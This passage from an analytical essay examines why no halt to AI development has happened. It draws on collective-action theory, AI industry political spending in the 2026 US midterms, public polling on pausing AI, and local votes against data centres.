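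The simplest explanation for the absence of a halt is that decision-makers judged continuing to be more beneficial than halting. People keep most technologies for this reason, and explaining why cities kept electric light doesn't require a theory of collective failure. Amodei opposes a pause partly for reasons of this kind.

In the game, someone who expects racing to turn out well would assign the payoff of 3 to both developers racing and the payoff of 1 to both pausing. If a lone racer gets 4 and a lone pauser gets 0, racing is then the right choice for everyone, and inspectors have no problem to solve. A campaigner who offers such a person better verification has misunderstood the disagreement, which is about how racing would turn out.

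This explanation is hard to separate from the one based on competition, because people who feel they have to continue also have a motive to believe that continuing is good. The best test would be a credible offer from China to halt at the same time as the United States, with inspections. If the United States accepted, that would show that competition had been the obstacle. A refusal would probably mean that American officials either wanted the benefits or did not trust the inspectors. The United States could test China in the same way, but neither government has publicly made such an offer.

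The explanation also leaves open whose benefits the decision-makers counted. A president who hears mostly from technology companies and their investors might honestly overestimate how much everyone else gains.

### Money in the 2026 elections

A halt would cost a few companies a great deal, while everyone else would each benefit only a little. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a pause would cost ten companies $1 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain three times what the companies lost. But a company could sensibly spend millions to defeat the pause, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to campaign for it, because each person would gain only $100 and would be unlikely to change the outcome.

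The AI industry organised for the 2026 midterm elections mainly through Leading the Future, a network of *super PACs*, political funds that can spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wanted one federal framework for AI instead of separate state laws. It had $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Meta had also set up its own super PAC, partly to resist state regulation, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025).

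One of Leading the Future's first advertisements, for a Texas candidate, was about technology investment and the race to beat China and did not mention AI. This suggests that its makers did not expect AI itself to win votes.

Most of the money for stricter regulation also came from the industry. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, a rival network, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter regulation, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's super PAC had raised by the time of the Scripps report. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. They funded a public debate about how strictly to regulate the industry, but neither funded an effort to stop it.

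Spending did not reliably win elections. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a congressional primary in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so the difference is weak evidence of its influence. In South Carolina, the network spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator who lost in a heavily Republican state.

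*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz together gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million according to NDTV Profit, or $474 million according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). This money should not all be counted as opposition to a pause, because these donors had other interests and Musk had publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down.

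Companies also influence policy by lobbying officials directly. This may matter more than campaign spending for technical rules that most voters will never hear about, like those Hendrycks says companies blocked.

### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Pollsters get the most agreement when they ask about careful development or safety rules, as in the Harris and Gallup surveys reported by The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) and Gold. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a poll that asked people to choose between developing AI carefully and staying ahead of China. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked only about speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*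 (2026).

Politico's poll came closest to asking about the pauses that campaigners want. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results, and IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) compares them with those from five other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey that distinguished slowing AI from stopping it.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | The question, in substance | Result |
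|---|---|---|---|
| Axios and Harris, 2025 | American public | Should businesses get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast despite errors? | 77% get it right, 23% move fast |
| Gallup, September 2025 | US adults | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
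| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue towards more powerful AI? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News and YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Slow down; very few want a complete stop |
| AP and NORC, published October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

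Around 80 percent support taking care with AI, while 48 percent support a pause, which is still clearly more than support continuing. People can want developers to pause work on more powerful systems without wanting to stop AI altogether, which may explain why the Politico and CBS polls seem to contradict each other. A change in opinion is unlikely to be the reason, because the polls took place within a week of each other.

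Many people also want things that conflict. Most respondents to the CBS poll thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted AI development to slow down. In the Politico poll, nearly half of 2024 Trump voters said the country should not fall behind others even if keeping up meant taking risks. Trump voters overall favoured a pause by 44 to 40 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance even if they made up half the sample.

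In the Politico poll, support for a pause ranged from 45 to 51 percent across the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, while support for continuing ranged from 31 to 40 percent. Public opposition is therefore a poor explanation for why no halt has been adopted, but people who prefer a pause may still not vote for one if they care more about prices or jobs.

### Data centres on the ballot

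Americans did vote on data centres, an issue related to AI, on 3 November 2026. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures to restrict them in ten states, of which the industry lost all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Other counts differ because some votes came in late and trackers disagree about what to include. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), for example, reports that 44 restrictions were approved.

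A vote in Maine imposed a 180-day moratorium, while 11 municipalities in Ohio passed outright bans. In Alhambra, California, 82 percent of voters supported a ban.

Local halts on data centres are common. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* refers to more than 300 local bans, and Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) counts more than 500 jurisdictions that had approved moratoria or bans before the elections. Any explanation of why halts are rare has to account for how readily towns adopt them.

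Olson's argument helps explain these votes, because a data centre's noise, water use and demand for electricity affect particular towns, giving its neighbours as much reason to organise as its owner. Capital B reports that citizens started more than half of the ballot initiatives. It also repeats a claim by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high figure, but even a much smaller advantage would show that the companies and their allies could not win these votes by outspending their opponents.

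Towns also face little of the competition in the two-developer game. A town that refuses a data centre gives up tax revenue, but its residents can still use ChatGPT, which runs on computers elsewhere. Towns usually have legal control over what companies build within their borders, but they cannot stop a training run in another state.

Local bans have barely slowed AI. Tom's Hardware reports that they had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. Even a governor's promise may not stop construction. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium.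 Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030, so a moratorium there would matter much more than a ban in one town, unless developers moved their projects elsewhere.

### Did voters want to pause AI itself?

Krueger argues that the voters were objecting to more than buildings and power bills and want AI development itself to pause. He cites polls showing support for a pause across parties, including one in which 70 percent of Democrats wanted American companies to pause alone until Congress acts.

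The exit polls partly support him. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to it. In an NBC poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than it helped, and 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

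But that question put AI and data centres together, so it cannot show which of them people had in mind. A survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026 asked about data centres and let people explain their views in their own words. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 65 percent opposed having one built in their community. Environmental damage came up in 28 percent of the responses, quality of life in 15 percent and higher utility costs in 10 percent. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

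These answers probably understate worries about AI, since the question was about a building and people will answer accordingly. They are still the best available evidence against Krueger's interpretation, because the respondents chose their own reasons. In Ohio, where voters passed about half the measures, a researcher who had polled the state told Fox 2 Detroit that people wanted local control and protection from rising electricity bills.

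CBS News found that data centres were not the most important issue in the elections, and Wisconsin voters in a pre-election poll ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Krueger is right that more people support a pause on AI than oppose it when pollsters ask directly, but he goes too far in treating the ballot measures as votes for a pause. A resident who wanted faster AI development and cheaper electricity could also have voted for a local ban.

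A vote in Congress may soon provide a better test of support for a halt than polls do. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Democrats then won majorities in both houses, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause at the top of their agenda. Trump could veto the bill, but a vote would still show which members support a halt. The Free Press Journal reports that analysts expect tighter regulation instead of broad bans.

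### Systems people already use

Reliance on AI does little to explain why governments have not paused training, because people could keep using existing models during a pause. The economy's reliance on AI spending may still play a part. Many investors see data-centre construction as a pillar of the economy, so a government might fear that a pause would hurt markets and jobs by interrupting construction.

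Reliance better explains the lack of interest in withdrawing systems already in service. The local bans and moratoria targeted construction, so voters could support them without giving up anything they used, as Austrians could when they rejected the reactor at Zwentendorf. Closing data centres that are already running would require people to give up services they use. WFTV notes that the centres' main use in the United States is still cloud computing, which stores files and runs other companies' software.

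More people are also using AI regularly. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 48 percent of voters used it at least monthly, up six points since June. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally. Someone who holds both views has little reason to give it up alone, like the students who would have paid for everyone on campus to leave TikTok.

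### Why hardly anyone tries Winner's method

Winner's method has all the difficulties of withdrawing a system people use, and a few more. One is that nobody makes money from the knowledge it produces. A software company has no reason to pay for an experiment that might show its customers they can manage without its software. A competitor might pay, but it would want to learn how to sell those customers a different product.

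An organisation that disconnects a system bears the cost, while others share what it learns. Suppose twenty tax offices use the same software. Switching it off for a week would cost one office $50,000 in overtime and delays, and the findings would be worth $10,000 to each of the twenty. The experiment would produce $200,000 in benefits for $50,000, but the office that ran it would be $40,000 worse off, so each would prefer to wait for another to go first.

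Switching off a system causes immediate disruption, and the manager who ordered it will have to answer for every late payment that month. The same manager would seldom be blamed for leaving the system on, because nobody has noticed how much the organization depends on it. A halt may also embarrass people by revealing that a department has spent years on work nobody needed.

Some engineers do disconnect their own systems on purpose. Netflix's program Chaos Monkey shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours to make sure that its service can survive a failure. Netflix suffers the disruption but also keeps the benefit, so it has a reason to continue. However, its engineers want to learn how to keep the service running, while Winner wanted people to ask whether they should keep using a system.

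The method also lacks a political movement. Supporters of a pause can name a catastrophe they hope to prevent, while a follower of Winner can promise only that people will learn something, possibly that they were right to use the technology. Yet many Americans share the worry behind his method. In the October 2026 poll, 62 percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, compared with 33 percent who saw a high risk of human extinction.

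A national government could overcome some of these obstacles. It runs hundreds of similar offices, so it could compensate the one that disconnected a system and use the findings in all the others. But a minister would still have to explain to the people waiting in that office why it had switched off a working system.
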